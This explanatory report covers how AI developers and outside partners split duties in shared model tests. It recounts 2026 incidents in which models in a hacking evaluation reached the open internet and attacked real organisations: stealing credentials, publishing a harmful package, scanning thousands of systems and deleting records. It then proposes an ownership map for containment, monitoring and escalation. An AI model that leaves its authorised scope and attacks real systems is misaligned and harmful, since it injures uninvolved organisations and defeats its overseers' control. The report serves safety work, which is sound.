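# Assigning responsibility for each step when an AI developer and an outside partner test a model together

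## How an AI test is divided between a developer and a partner

Companies that build large AI models test them before release to learn what a model can do and whether its protections work, and they often share this testing with outsiders. In a shared test, the developer is the company that built the model, and the partner is the outside firm or public institute that runs the test or supplies the environment for it. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI traced its use of outside testers to the launch of GPT-4 in 2023.

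Early tests mostly consisted of questions and answers. Newer ones let a model work for hours with software tools, so a mistake in the set-up can affect people who have nothing to do with the test. In September 2026, the developer Anthropic counted seven test runs that year in which its Claude models got into the systems of real organisations through a test environment that an outside firm had built.

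### Who takes part, and why

Some partners sell testing as a service. Irregular, a security company, builds simulated computer networks and measures how well a model can attack them. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* names both OpenAI and Anthropic as users of the company's tests.

Other partners are government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Since November 2024, nine countries and the European Union have belonged to a network that works on common testing methods, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). The institutes have expertise that companies mostly lack. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) singles out cybersecurity, intelligence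 analysis and threat modelling.

An independent reviewer may examine a developer's evidence without running any tests. METR, an evaluation organisation that also does its own testing, read non-public material behind Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that claim. Anthropic's own staff could have reached the same conclusion, but if they had found the support adequate, outsiders would have had less reason to believe them.

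The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, sees three uses for outside assessment: confirming the developer's own work, testing the same claims by different methods, and adding expertise or staff the developer lacks. Anthropic similarly said it used partners in its cyber tests to get more varied environments than it could build alone and an independent view of its models. The Forum also pointed out that internal teams know their systems far better than any outside assessor, and that few outside organisations can do this work rigorously and securely.

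A partner's independence makes oversight harder, because a partner that designs its own test will know things about it that the developer does not. But if the developer dictates every detail, the partner will find little that the developer had not already thought to look for. Some division of knowledge therefore comes from the independence that makes an outside partner useful, rather than from sloppiness.

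### Why some tests run with reduced safeguards

A released model usually has two kinds of safeguards. It is trained to refuse harmful requests, and the developer also runs classifiers, which are separate filters that read the model's inputs and outputs and block prohibited material such as malware. In a test with reduced safeguards, the developer or the partner turns off such filters to measure what the model can do without them.

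A filter that blocks an attack also hides whether the model could have carried it out. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warned in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that safeguards built for deployment can hide the full extent of a model's abilities. A developer that sees only the filtered performance may underestimate the danger and design weaker protections than the model needs.

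The term "reduced safeguards" can describe very different models. Anthropic has given government testers versions ranging from unprotected to fully safeguarded. Some tests use a "helpful-only" model, which a developer has trained to answer any request, harmful or not. The Claude models in the 2026 incidents, by contrast, kept their safety training and lacked only the outer filters and monitoring. If an agreement specifies only "reduced safeguards", the partner has to guess which protections remain.

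Without the filters, safety depends more on the test environment. Its main barrier is the sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the model's actions inside the test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) states that such testing "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". The company's later post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), adds that cyber tests reward persistence and creative ways around obstacles, and that testers repeat them many thousands of times. An escape from the intended boundaries then becomes likely at some point, even if it is very rare in any single run.

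Relying on the sandbox instead of classifiers also moves protection from one organisation to another, because the developer normally builds and runs the classifiers, while the partner often builds and runs the sandbox. A developer that agrees to switch off its classifiers is relying on network settings that it may never have inspected. The partner may not know how much the classifiers had been blocking.

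Closing the sandbox completely would solve much of this, but Irregular and UK AISI both argue that a test without internet access can miss part of the threat, because real attackers use the internet. UK AISI deliberately gave models internet access in a cyber test in July 2026, with the classifiers off. After some of the models took actions against real people and organisations, UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) required staff to justify internet access each time in future, instead of granting it by default in such tests.

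### One test from agreement to report

One example is a capture-the-flag test, a common way to measure hacking skill. The model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag.

The developer and the partner first agree on terms. OpenAI has its assessors sign non-disclosure agreements and offers them money or free use of its models, neither of which depends on the result. Under its published contract excerpts, assessors need written approval before they publish, and the outputs of unreleased models are OpenAI's confidential information. If something goes wrong, the partner's best evidence may therefore be material that it has promised not to share.

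The agreement should also define the test's scope, meaning the systems and actions it permits. In August 2026, after two partners had reported incidents, OpenAI (2026) announced a review of how it agrees on scope with outside testers. The review would also cover requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and expectations for isolation, credentials, monitoring and stopping. These are ordinary operational questions, but even a large developer still had to work out its approach to them after years of outside testing.

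The developer then gives the partner access to the model, which usually stays on the developer's servers. The partner sends it requests through an application programming interface (API), using a key that works much like a password. Charnock and colleagues call this black-box access, meaning the partner can query the model and read its answers, and sometimes its written reasoning, but cannot examine its inner workings. The developer may also share documentation and some of its own test results. OpenAI also grants some assessors "zero data retention", meaning it does not store what passes between them and the model. This protects the partner's material but can leave the partner with the only full record of the test.

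In a commercial test, the partner typically builds the simulated network, invents a target and decides what the machines can connect to. Either organisation may supply the harness, which is the software that gives the model its tools and passes messages back and forth, and the prompt, which is the instructions the model receives. In the 2026 Irregular evaluations, Anthropic told the model in the prompt that it had no internet access, but the partner's environment left that access open.

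Then the runs begin. A run is one attempt by a model at one test task. On each turn, the harness shows the model the latest response from the simulated network, the model replies with a command, and the harness carries it out inside the sandbox. A run can last hundreds of turns. Its transcript contains the messages, reasoning and actions, while separate network logs record the connections that the commands open.

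In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular said a typical job involves thousands of simulations or more, across at least two models, in about 48 to 72 hours. Nobody can read that many transcripts in that time, and waiting a day for the other organisation to answer a question may hold up a third of the test.

Finally, the partner scores the runs and sends the results to the developer. The developer considers them when deciding whether to release the model, and often publishes a summary. If the partner wants to publish its own account, OpenAI first checks it for confidentiality and accuracy. *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (OpenAI, 2026) asks that such reports state which model the partner tested, with what tools, harness and safeguards, and how the partner checked that the score was valid. Those details help readers interpret a score, and would also help an investigator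 if someone recorded them before the test rather than from memory afterwards.

### What each organisation can see

The developer knows how it trained the model and which filters it switched off, and its servers receive the requests. The partner knows how it wired the test network, and its machines carry the traffic. The developer can therefore often read the model's description of its actions, while the partner can usually check where the data went. Contracts change this division. With zero data retention, the developer may hold no transcripts, but if it runs the partner's test on its own machines, it may hold nearly everything.

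In two cases discovered in July 2026, one party found a problem and told the other. UK AISI's security staff, who could see the network traffic, noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July, and the institute ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. OpenAI, whose model was one of those involved, learned of the events from UK AISI on 3 August. In the Irregular case, the developer found the problem: Anthropic discovered it by searching transcripts and informed Irregular on 27 July. Until that search, neither company had known that the internet was reachable from the test.

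The party that holds the test records can still overlook what is in them. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set of runs with internet access, which its staff came across in August while gathering files for METR.

A developer can count the requests that arrive under an access key, but it needs the tester to identify which of them belong to a planned run. In an account of attacks on its own systems, METR (2026) described how a thief stole one of its keys to publicly available models and spent credits worth about $600,000 over three weeks. METR's staff were used to heavy traffic and odd error messages from large tests, and because the credits were free, no bill arrived to alert them.

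A setting that turns off a model's safeguards can also turn off logging. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that a setting for contractors who gave Anthropic feedback on its models stopped the filters from blocking exchanges, and also stopped the logging of flagged ones. These contractors were not evaluators, but the same fault could occur in a shared test if the developer believed it was still recording warnings and the partner could not check.

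### Six duties and their owners

Someone has to perform six duties in any shared test of this kind.

1. Configure: set up the sandbox, network, target, prompt and safeguards so that they match the agreed scope.
2. Verify: check, before the runs begin, that the actual set-up is the one that both organisations agreed on.
3. Monitor: watch the runs for actions outside the scope while there is still time to halt them.
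4. Escalate: bring a suspected problem to the people who can act on it, in both organisations and, where necessary, outside them.
5. Preserve evidence: keep the transcripts, network logs and settings that show what happened.
6. Approve resumption: decide when a test that someone stopped may start again.

Each duty is divided into steps, and each step needs an accountable owner, the one named person or role that answers for the step and has the authority to decide on it. The doer is whoever carries out the work. For example, an engineer at the partner might close the network connections while the partner's head of testing is the accountable owner of that step. If the engineer falls ill, someone else can do the work, and the head of testing is still the accountable owner. An ownership map is a table that lists the steps and the people assigned to each.

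Delegating a step makes it easy to confuse doing it with deciding whether it was done well enough. In the contractor case, outside vendors vetted the roughly 50,000 people who had access to the unfiltered models, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less capable kind of attacker that Anthropic worried about. Somebody still had to decide whether the vetting was good enough for this kind of access, and the vendors were poorly placed to judge their own work.

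A handoff is the point where work, information or authority passes from one person or organisation to another. Sending an API key is an obvious example, because both organisations notice if it doesn't arrive. They can also hand over an assumption about the network without either noticing, and the test will still run if the assumption is false.

Stop authority is the right to halt a run or a whole test without asking anyone first. The partner can stop a test by shutting down its machines, and the developer can do so by cutting off access to the model. But a junior analyst who sees something alarming at night may be able to end the test and still hesitate because nobody has given her the authority.

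Legal liability, meaning who must pay damages or face a penalty, is separate from accountability for a step. Each step must have one accountable owner before the test starts. Contracts and courts determine liability, often long after the event, and both companies may be liable for the same harm. After the Irregular incidents, Anthropic wrote that many factors had contributed, but that it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. This committed Anthropic to making the fixes but left open what either company might owe to the organisations whose systems the models had entered.

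## What happened in the Irregular evaluations of 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all put models through Irregular's hacking tests in 2026. Some of these tests had open internet access, which by every published account nobody intended, and models from all four developers got into the systems of real organisations. The companies' descriptions of the fault differ most on the details that would show who was responsible for preventing it.

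### What Anthropic found

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a sealed test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then searched its own test records for similar incidents. On 30 July, it reported that it had examined 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. It had found three incidents across six runs, the earliest in April.

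All three took place in capture-the-flag tests that Irregular had built, each with a different fictional scenario.

- In the first, the invented target company shared its name with a real website. In four runs the model had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked that instead. It took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In September, Anthropic added that the model had also deleted records.
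- In the second, a single run, the model published a harmful software package in a public registry. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to get into a security company's database.
- In the third, also a single run, the target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours while the model was still working. The model went looking for its target, scanned about 9,000 systems and broke into one company's application.

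Those totals are now out of date because the transcripts Anthropic's first search missed contained a fourth incident, which moved the earliest date back to January 2026 and raised the number of runs to seven. SecurityWeek reported that the model in that run had disabled its assigned target. According to Anthropic, the model broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort the task. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further case of similar severity.

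In three of the four incidents, the model turned to outside systems after it lost or could not reach its assigned target. The harm required an open network, but often the exercise was already broken by then.

Anthropic has also changed its mind about the models. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed. It now thinks that biased reasoning and recklessness contributed, but still believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

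### What OpenAI, Meta and Google confirmed

OpenAI published its account on 4 August, which also covered a separate incident at UK AISI in which the internet access was deliberate. In the Irregular case, OpenAI's models had been told that they had no internet access. One of them attacked a real website that had the same name as the fictional target, then found and used credentials to operate the site. OpenAI did not identify the model or give the date of the run. It relied on Irregular's investigation for part of its account, including the finding that the damage had not spread beyond the site's own data.

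Meta confirmed its case the same week, as Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Irregular had told Meta about the problem, and Meta was investigating, according to StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*, a Romanian article that relays reporting by CNBC. An entry in the OECD's public database of AI incidents, *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026), identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and mentions changes to the outside company's systems. An AI system wrote that summary, so both details need better support.

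Google was the last to disclose its breaches, and did so only after questions from the *Wall Street Journal*. On 18 September it confirmed that its Gemini model had got into the systems of three companies in May, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*. One company had the same name as the fictional target, and the model guessed a password. In two other runs, the model searched the web for the name and found login details belonging to other companies. Irregular had told Google about the breaches in late July, as Gulf News reported in *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*.

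| Developer | When the runs took place | When the developer confirmed them | Whose systems the models entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January 2026, and from April | 30 July; fourth incident in September | Three organisations in the first three incidents, and others in the fourth |
| OpenAI | Not stated | 4 August | One website |
| Meta | Unclear | Week of 3 August | One company |
| Google | May 2026 | 18 September | Three companies |

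Irregular wrote that different models had attacked the same real domain, so one victim may appear in several rows, and adding up the last column would not give a reliable total. Irregular has described the number of cases as "a handful" without giving a figure.

According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, Google had not disclosed the intrusions because it thought that intrusions which did the companies no harm did not warrant disclosure. Google also said it did not consider them a case of misalignment, because the model had stopped each time once it realised the systems were real. A result from Anthropic weakens that argument. One of its models also stopped on recognising a real company, but when Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. Google's model may be more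 dependable, but three stops out of three are weak evidence of that, and a developer could not rely on them when planning a test.

### Misunderstanding or misconfiguration

Early in its July report, Anthropic blamed "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner", but later it blamed a misconfiguration that neither company had known about. These are different failures. If there was a misunderstanding, Irregular may have known that the internet was on while Anthropic thought it was off, and a single email could have exposed the difference. If neither company knew about the setting, both wrongly believed the internet was off, so talking to each other would not have helped and somebody needed to test the network.

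Irregular's account also leaves unclear whether a wrong setting was the whole problem. Irregular wrote that internet access was "unintentionally made available", which sounds like a setting that nobody knew about. But it also defended controlled access as "at times critical for realistic evaluations", which would have been irrelevant if the only problem had been a wrong setting. Its planned improvements include a clearer process for agreeing on each test's set-up with customers, "to prevent future misunderstandings".

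Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) also reports, citing an unnamed source, that Irregular had cut off all internet access for the models it tests and did not plan to restore it until it had a new process for containing them. The plan to restore access suggests that Irregular had deliberately given models internet access in some of its tests.

Perhaps Irregular had both open and closed scenarios, and a closed one ended up with an open one's settings. Or customers may have received an open scenario believing it was closed. Both explanations are guesses. The companies have not published the network settings or the documents in which they agreed on the set-up, which would probably settle the question.

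OpenAI reported that it also thought the tests were closed, which makes a misunderstanding limited to Anthropic and Irregular less likely. The two developers could have misunderstood Irregular independently, but it seems more likely that both relied on the same wrong description or made the same unchecked assumption.

The problem also went unnoticed for months. According to Anthropic and Google, models reached the internet in January, April and May, but Anthropic discovered this only in July. Whatever caused the first open connection, someone could have found it during those months by trying to load an outside web page from the test machines. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Semafor that keeping models off the internet during a test was a matter of "basic control measures".

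### What the models were told

According to Anthropic, the prompts in all four of its incidents stated that there was no internet access, but none specified which systems were in scope or limited where the model could look for the flag. Irregular, by contrast, says the instructions in the name-clash scenario included the target's name and the internal addresses where the model should find it, and that in a handful of cases models went after the real domain "despite receiving no such instructions".

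Both descriptions can be true, because a prompt can give a model an address without forbidding it to look elsewhere. But they place the fault differently. In Irregular's version, the model ignored its directions, while in Anthropic's, nobody had told it where to stop. The exact wording of the prompt would show how clear those directions were. Anthropic has released a transcript of the package incident, but Irregular was writing about the name clash.

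It is also unclear who wrote which part of the prompt. Anthropic calls it "our evaluation prompt", but in a typical test Irregular gives the model its instructions, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*. Perhaps Irregular supplied the scenario and Anthropic added the sentence about the internet. If so, Anthropic was describing a network that another company controlled.

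In July, Anthropic thought it likely that a clear statement of scope would have kept the models off the internet. Its later experiments cast some doubt on this. Anthropic replayed parts of the package run with a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the reminder was the last thing the model had read, the model stopped immediately 90% of the time. When the reminder came three turns earlier, it did so 40% of the time. A rule given at the start of a run that lasts hundreds of turns might therefore lose much of its effect. But the model was already pursuing its attack when it read these reminders, and a rule it reads before starting may work better.

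### One issue or several

In its post of 14 August, Irregular wrote that every disclosure after Anthropic's concerned "the same underlying issue". It added that the issue came from "a single evaluation scenario" and that the cases were "not materially separate incidents".

This fits OpenAI's case well, because that case involved both the open network and the name clash. It also fits Google's first intrusion. Too little is known about Meta's case to tell whether it fits, although Irregular's spokesperson told Martin that all three cases then public were "the exact same evaluation-environment issue".

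However, if Anthropic's report is right, the claim about a single scenario is wrong as a description of everything that happened. Anthropic found its first three incidents in three different scenarios. Only one incident depended on the company name, so the other two would have happened even if Irregular had chosen a safe one.

The weaker claim that all the incidents had the same technical cause may be correct, but the models reached the internet by three different routes. In the name-clash runs, the model's own machine had a direct connection. In the package run, the model used credentials it had found during the task. In the run with the expired target, it connected through the target machines. One wrong setting could explain all three routes if it left the whole test network open, but several separate mistakes could also explain them.

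Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, "A shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". In practice, one repair may close the network for everyone, but each scenario still needs its own check before it runs, and each organisation that a model entered needs its own warning.

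Five weeks later, Google disclosed three intrusions. In two of them, the model used login details it had found online to get into companies whose names had nothing to do with the scenario. Irregular had mentioned only one case in which a model strayed to another site and found credentials there. Google's runs may all have started from the same scenario, which would support Irregular's explanation of the cause, but Irregular's description of the consequences was incomplete.

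The post's introduction was misleading as well. Irregular wrote that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers". Google had made none, although Irregular had told it about the breaches more than two weeks earlier. Further down, the post refers more accurately to "some of the relevant parties". A duty of confidentiality may have prevented Irregular from naming Google, but Irregular could still have said that the public list was incomplete.

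### Which duties failed

In August, Anthropic conceded that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of Irregular's environment. The table separates what the companies have admitted about each duty from what one can only infer.

| Duty | What the companies admit | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the network is closed | Anthropic: neither company knew it was open, and careful validation beforehand would have helped | Each company may have assumed that the other had checked |
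| Check the fictional company's name | Irregular: its initial review missed the real domain, through "human oversight" | Irregular owned this check in practice, and no developer repeated it |
| State the scope in the prompt | Anthropic: none of its four prompts did so | Nobody had to approve the combined instructions |
| Keep the target available | Anthropic: one target shut down in the middle of a run | Nobody had matched the target's lifetime to the length of the run |
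| Watch the logs during the run | Anthropic: real-time monitoring would have helped. Irregular: the industry's current tools are inadequate | Nobody had the job of halting a run that reached the internet |
| Review the transcripts afterwards | Anthropic: it generally reviewed only a sample, by automated means | The samples missed the incidents, or nobody recognised them |

Responsibility is clearest for the name check, which belonged to Irregular because its engineers chose the name. Irregular offered three explanations for the failure: human oversight, a little-known domain, and the general risk that someone registers a matching domain after the test is designed. Woodward objected that only one of these could be the actual cause. That seems too strict, since a person can overlook a domain partly because it is obscure. But obscurity is a poor excuse, because a simple lookup finds a little-known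 domain as easily as a famous one. The third explanation seems more like a lesson for future tests, and Irregular has not said that it applied here.

Keeping the target available is easy to overlook because an unreachable target looks like a technical nuisance rather than a danger. According to The Indian Express, Irregular sometimes gives models impossible tasks on purpose and scores the techniques they try. There is no evidence that it did so in these incidents, but the practice means someone has to know whether a target is unreachable by design or by accident, and what a persistent model might attack instead.

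Irregular defended itself on log monitoring by arguing that the logs of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity by design, so ordinary security tools flag most of the permitted actions too. The incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec told The Record that this seemed like a problem to solve before offering the service.

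It is hard for a monitor to distinguish permitted attacks from forbidden ones. A closed test needs only a much simpler alarm, because any connection to an outside address, apart from the link to the model itself, is a violation whatever the model does with it. The seven runs at Anthropic lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so there was also time to react. But if Irregular's staff were used to tests with some internet access, outside traffic may not have looked wrong to them. Whether the original fault was a misunderstanding therefore matters for monitoring too.

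Reviewing a sample of transcripts was unlikely to make up for this, because the six runs were among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Someone who read a random tenth of the runs would have slightly less than an even chance of seeing any of the six, and would then have to recognise what was wrong. Anthropic did not say how large its samples were.

It is unclear who ran the tests. Anthropic called them evaluations "we regularly run before release", while Irregular wrote that "we routinely run evaluations" for its customers. The arrangement may have varied between developers, since Anthropic could search its own transcripts while OpenAI relied partly on Irregular's findings. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular has identified a person or role responsible for watching these runs. Woodward pointed out that Irregular also named no owners for the corrective measures it listed.

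## How to build the ownership map

Before a test, the two organisations can write down who will decide what, so that every duty has an owner. Project managers already have a tool for this.

### The responsibility matrix

A responsibility matrix is a table with tasks down the side and people or roles across the top. In its best-known version, RACI, each cell holds one of four letters:

- R, responsible: this person does the work.
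- A, accountable: this person answers for the result and has the final say. Each task has only one.
- C, consulted: this person gives advice before the decision.
- I, informed: this person hears about the decision afterwards.

The origin of RACI is unclear, but management writers were describing similar grids, called "linear responsibility charts", by the 1960s. Security teams also use RACI. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2026) includes a RACI matrix for security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation's systems for attacks.

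The matrix goes wrong in a few common ways. People mix up R and A because "responsible" and "accountable" mean nearly the same thing in everyday English. Managers settle a dispute by giving two people the A, and each then waits for the other. Too many people get a C because nobody likes to be left out, and every extra adviser can delay a decision. Some rows, such as "security" or "monitoring", are so broad that everyone can accept them without agreeing on anything specific.

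Inside one company, a common boss backs the accountable person's authority. A developer and an outside partner have no common boss, so an accountable person at the developer cannot instruct an engineer at the partner unless the contract allows it.

The ownership map is a responsibility matrix adapted to these conditions. It keeps the accountable owner, the doers and the people to inform, and adds a deputy, a contact route and a time limit. It has no column for people to consult. Anyone whose advice the owner needs to make a decision is one of the doers and must give that advice in time. Everyone else can hear about the decision afterwards.

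### Filling in the map

Each row should be a decision rather than a department. A row labeled "Can any test machine reach an outside address?" requires somebody to answer that question. If the row is labeled "Network security" instead, the department's staff could do their job well without ever asking whether this particular test is closed.

The test leads on each side can find the decisions by walking through a single run from start to finish and writing down every choice someone has to make. Some are easy to miss, such as how long the simulated target needs to last.

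Each decision then gets one accountable owner. The owner can be a role, such as shift lead, as long as exactly one person holds it at a time and the map shows who that is. When either organisation could own a decision, the better choice is usually the one that can see the relevant facts and change the outcome. Checks are an exception, because a check is more useful if its owner didn't do the work being checked.

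The deputy takes over when the owner is ill, asleep or on a plane, and has the same authority, because a deputy who needed the owner's permission couldn't act when the owner was unreachable.

A documented contact route can still fail. In 2026, a researcher at the security company GitGuardian found internal keys belonging to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in a public code repository. Nine notification emails went unanswered, according to Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026). A report through CISA's own platform also failed to get through, because the platform handles flaws that affect the wider community rather than CISA itself. The warning got through only when a reporter called. CISA, which advises other organizations on handling such reports, admitted that its reporting channels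 "were not well defined".

CISA and four allied agencies now advise software suppliers to acknowledge a report within two or three business days, and to keep reports out of customer support channels, where staff may overlook them. In a shared test, an alarm should likewise not go to the account manager who negotiated the contract. But it needs a much faster reply than the agencies advise, because a test of two or three days could end before anyone responded.

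Finally, the map must record each handoff. When the partner's infrastructure lead sends the network settings to the developer's security lead, the security lead becomes responsible for checking them.

A useful acknowledgement restates what the receiver now believes and will do next. "Thanks, got it" confirms only that the file arrived. The receiver might instead write, "You have closed every outside connection except the link to the model. I will test that from the model's machine and from the targets before Monday afternoon." The infrastructure lead can then reply that the targets still download software updates.

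### A worked example

Suppose a developer in San Francisco hires a partner in London to test how well an unreleased model can hack. The test is a capture-the-flag exercise without internet access, and the developer's classifiers are off. The runs start on a Monday at 17:00 in London (09:00 in San Francisco) and last 60 hours. The partner builds the network and the target, and both organisations write parts of the prompt. The example is invented, including the time limits.

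In the table, D means the developer, P means the partner, and all times are London times.

| Decision | Accountable owner | Doers | Deputy | Inform | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the scope | D: head of external testing | D and P: test leads | D: evaluation director | P: head of testing | Wednesday before the test, 17:00 |
| Choose which safeguards to switch off | D: safeguards lead | D: access engineer | D: senior safeguards engineer | P: head of testing | Thursday, 17:00 |
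| Approve the network settings | P: infrastructure lead | P: network engineer | P: senior network engineer | D: security lead | Friday, 12:00 |
| Approve the target's name, addresses and lifetime | P: scenario lead | P: scenario designer | P: senior designer | D: evaluation lead | Friday, 12:00 |
| Approve the complete prompt | D: evaluation lead | D: evaluation engineer; P: scenario designer | D: senior evaluation engineer | P: scenario lead | Friday, 18:00 |
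| Confirm that no test machine can reach the internet | D: security lead | D: security engineer | D: security manager | P: infrastructure lead | Monday, 16:30 |
| Start the runs | P: head of testing | P: test engineer | P: deputy head of testing | D: head of external testing | Monday, 17:00 |
| Halt runs that leave the scope | P: shift lead | P: analysts on shift | P: on-call test engineer | D: duty officer | 5 minutes after an alarm |
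| Declare an incident | P: incident lead | P: shift lead; D: duty officer | P: deputy incident lead | D: incident lead | 30 minutes after an alarm |
| Warn outside organisations | D: incident lead | D: security staff | D: deputy incident lead | P: incident lead | 24 hours after the declaration |
| Freeze the records on both sides | P: records manager | D and P: storage staff | P: senior records officer | D: incident lead | 1 hour after the declaration |
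| Approve a restart | D: head of safety | D and P: test leads | D: chief security officer | P: head of testing | None; the test stays stopped |

Phone numbers and the shift roster belong on a separate sheet, because they change more often than the map does.

The shift lead is responsible for halting runs, but every analyst on shift can also stop them, as can the developer's duty officer, who can cut off access to the model. If the developer notices a problem first, as Anthropic did in July, the duty officer calls the partner's incident lead, so that the same person always decides whether there is an incident.

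The prompt has a single owner even though two organisations write it. An evaluation lead who has to sign off the prompt sees all of it, so she can notice if it never states the scope.

### Four checks on a finished map

Before the test, the two organisations should confirm four things:

1. Every step has an owner.
2. No step has two.
3. Every owner has the access and authority that the step needs.
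4. Someone can reach every owner in time.

Decisions that nobody thought to list are harder to spot than blank cells. One way to find these missing rows is to take past incidents and ask who in the map would have had to prevent each failure. The open network falls to the partner's infrastructure lead, with the developer's security lead as a check. The clash with a real company's name and the expired target fall to the scenario lead, and the missing statement of scope falls to the evaluation lead.

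But no row in the table covers reviewing transcripts after the test, so the map above fails the first check and needs a thirteenth row.

Double ownership is often easy to miss in the wording of an entry. For example, "Head of testing, subject to approval by the security lead" gives the decision to the security lead, regardless of the column heading. If both people have something to decide, each decision needs its own row.

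Access and authority take more work to check. The security lead in San Francisco is supposed to confirm that no test machine can reach the internet, but the machines belong to the partner and she may have no login. The partner might refuse to give her one, perhaps because the same system holds other customers' material. She could then ask a partner engineer to run her tests while she watches his screen. If the partner won't allow that either, she can't own this step, and it is better to learn that on the Thursday than after the runs have started.

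Likewise, the partner's records manager can order his own colleagues to keep their logs, but he can't require the developer's storage staff to do the same unless the contract gives him that right.

The shorter the time limit, the faster an owner must be reachable. The head of safety can be on a long flight, because a stopped test can wait for her, but the shift lead has five minutes. The developer's incident lead will be asleep for roughly a third of the 60 hours, so either his phone has to wake him or his deputy should live in another time zone. The only convincing way to check that owners can be reached is to call their numbers at an inconvenient hour.

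### How small misunderstandings add up

Each handoff carries some risk that the two sides come away with different beliefs. Even if each risk is small, the risks can add up over a whole test.

Call the chance of an unshared assumption at one handoff p, and the number of handoffs n. A single handoff goes well with probability 1 − p. If the handoffs are independent, all n go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one unshared assumption is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 12 handoffs and a 2% chance at each:

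1 − 0.98¹² ≈ 1 − 0.785 = 0.215, or about 21.5%.

Both the 12 handoffs and the 2% risk at each are invented numbers, but the formula is still useful for comparing remedies. If better acknowledgements halved the risk at each handoff to 1%, the total would fall to about 11.4%. Cutting the number of handoffs from 12 to six would have almost the same effect. A developer that runs ten such tests a year, each with 12 handoffs at the original 2% risk, has about a 91% chance of at least one unshared assumption.

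Most unshared assumptions do no harm. For example, the partner may think the report is due on Friday when the developer expects it on Thursday.

The calculation's weakest assumption is that the misunderstandings are independent. One wrong description of the network, for instance, could mislead several people at once. If a single error caused every misunderstanding, the chance of at least one would be only 2%. With any other pattern of dependence, it would be between 2% and 24%, which is 12 times 2%. A low figure isn't very reassuring, though, because the misunderstandings would then occur together, and the person checking the network could share the mistaken belief of the person who configured it.

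### Evidence from hospitals

Hospitals have studied handoffs for longer than AI companies have. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, tested a routine called I-PASS at nine children's hospital programmes in the United States and Canada. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver. In the last step, the doctor taking over repeats the main points back.

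At each site, the researchers counted errors for six months, spent six months introducing the routine, and then counted again for six months at the same time of year. Residents, who are doctors in specialist training, attended a two-hour workshop and a one-hour role-play session. Senior doctors watched them hand over patients and gave feedback, and a campaign promoted the routine with posters and a logo. Research nurses searched the records for suspected errors. Two doctors then classified each case without knowing whether it came from before or after the change.

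| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Harm from preventable errors | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that nobody could have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |

The study covered 10,740 admissions. Errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%, while unpreventable harm hardly changed, as we would expect if better handoffs caused the improvement. The spoken handoff took 2.5 minutes per patient, compared with 2.4 before.

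But the study had no control group, and Starmer and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot prove that I-PASS caused the improvement. The nurses who looked for errors knew which period they were in. The two doctors agreed on the basic classification in only 70% of cases and settled the rest by discussion. The hospitals introduced everything at once, so nobody can tell whether repeating information back mattered more than the workshop or the posters.

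The results also varied a lot between hospitals. Errors fell significantly at six of the nine sites. At one of the other three, they rose from 22.1 to 26.0 per 100 admissions, although that could be chance. At one hospital they fell from 54.0 to 29.8, and without that hospital, the overall reduction shrinks from 23% to about 17%. Medication errors, the most common type, did not change significantly.

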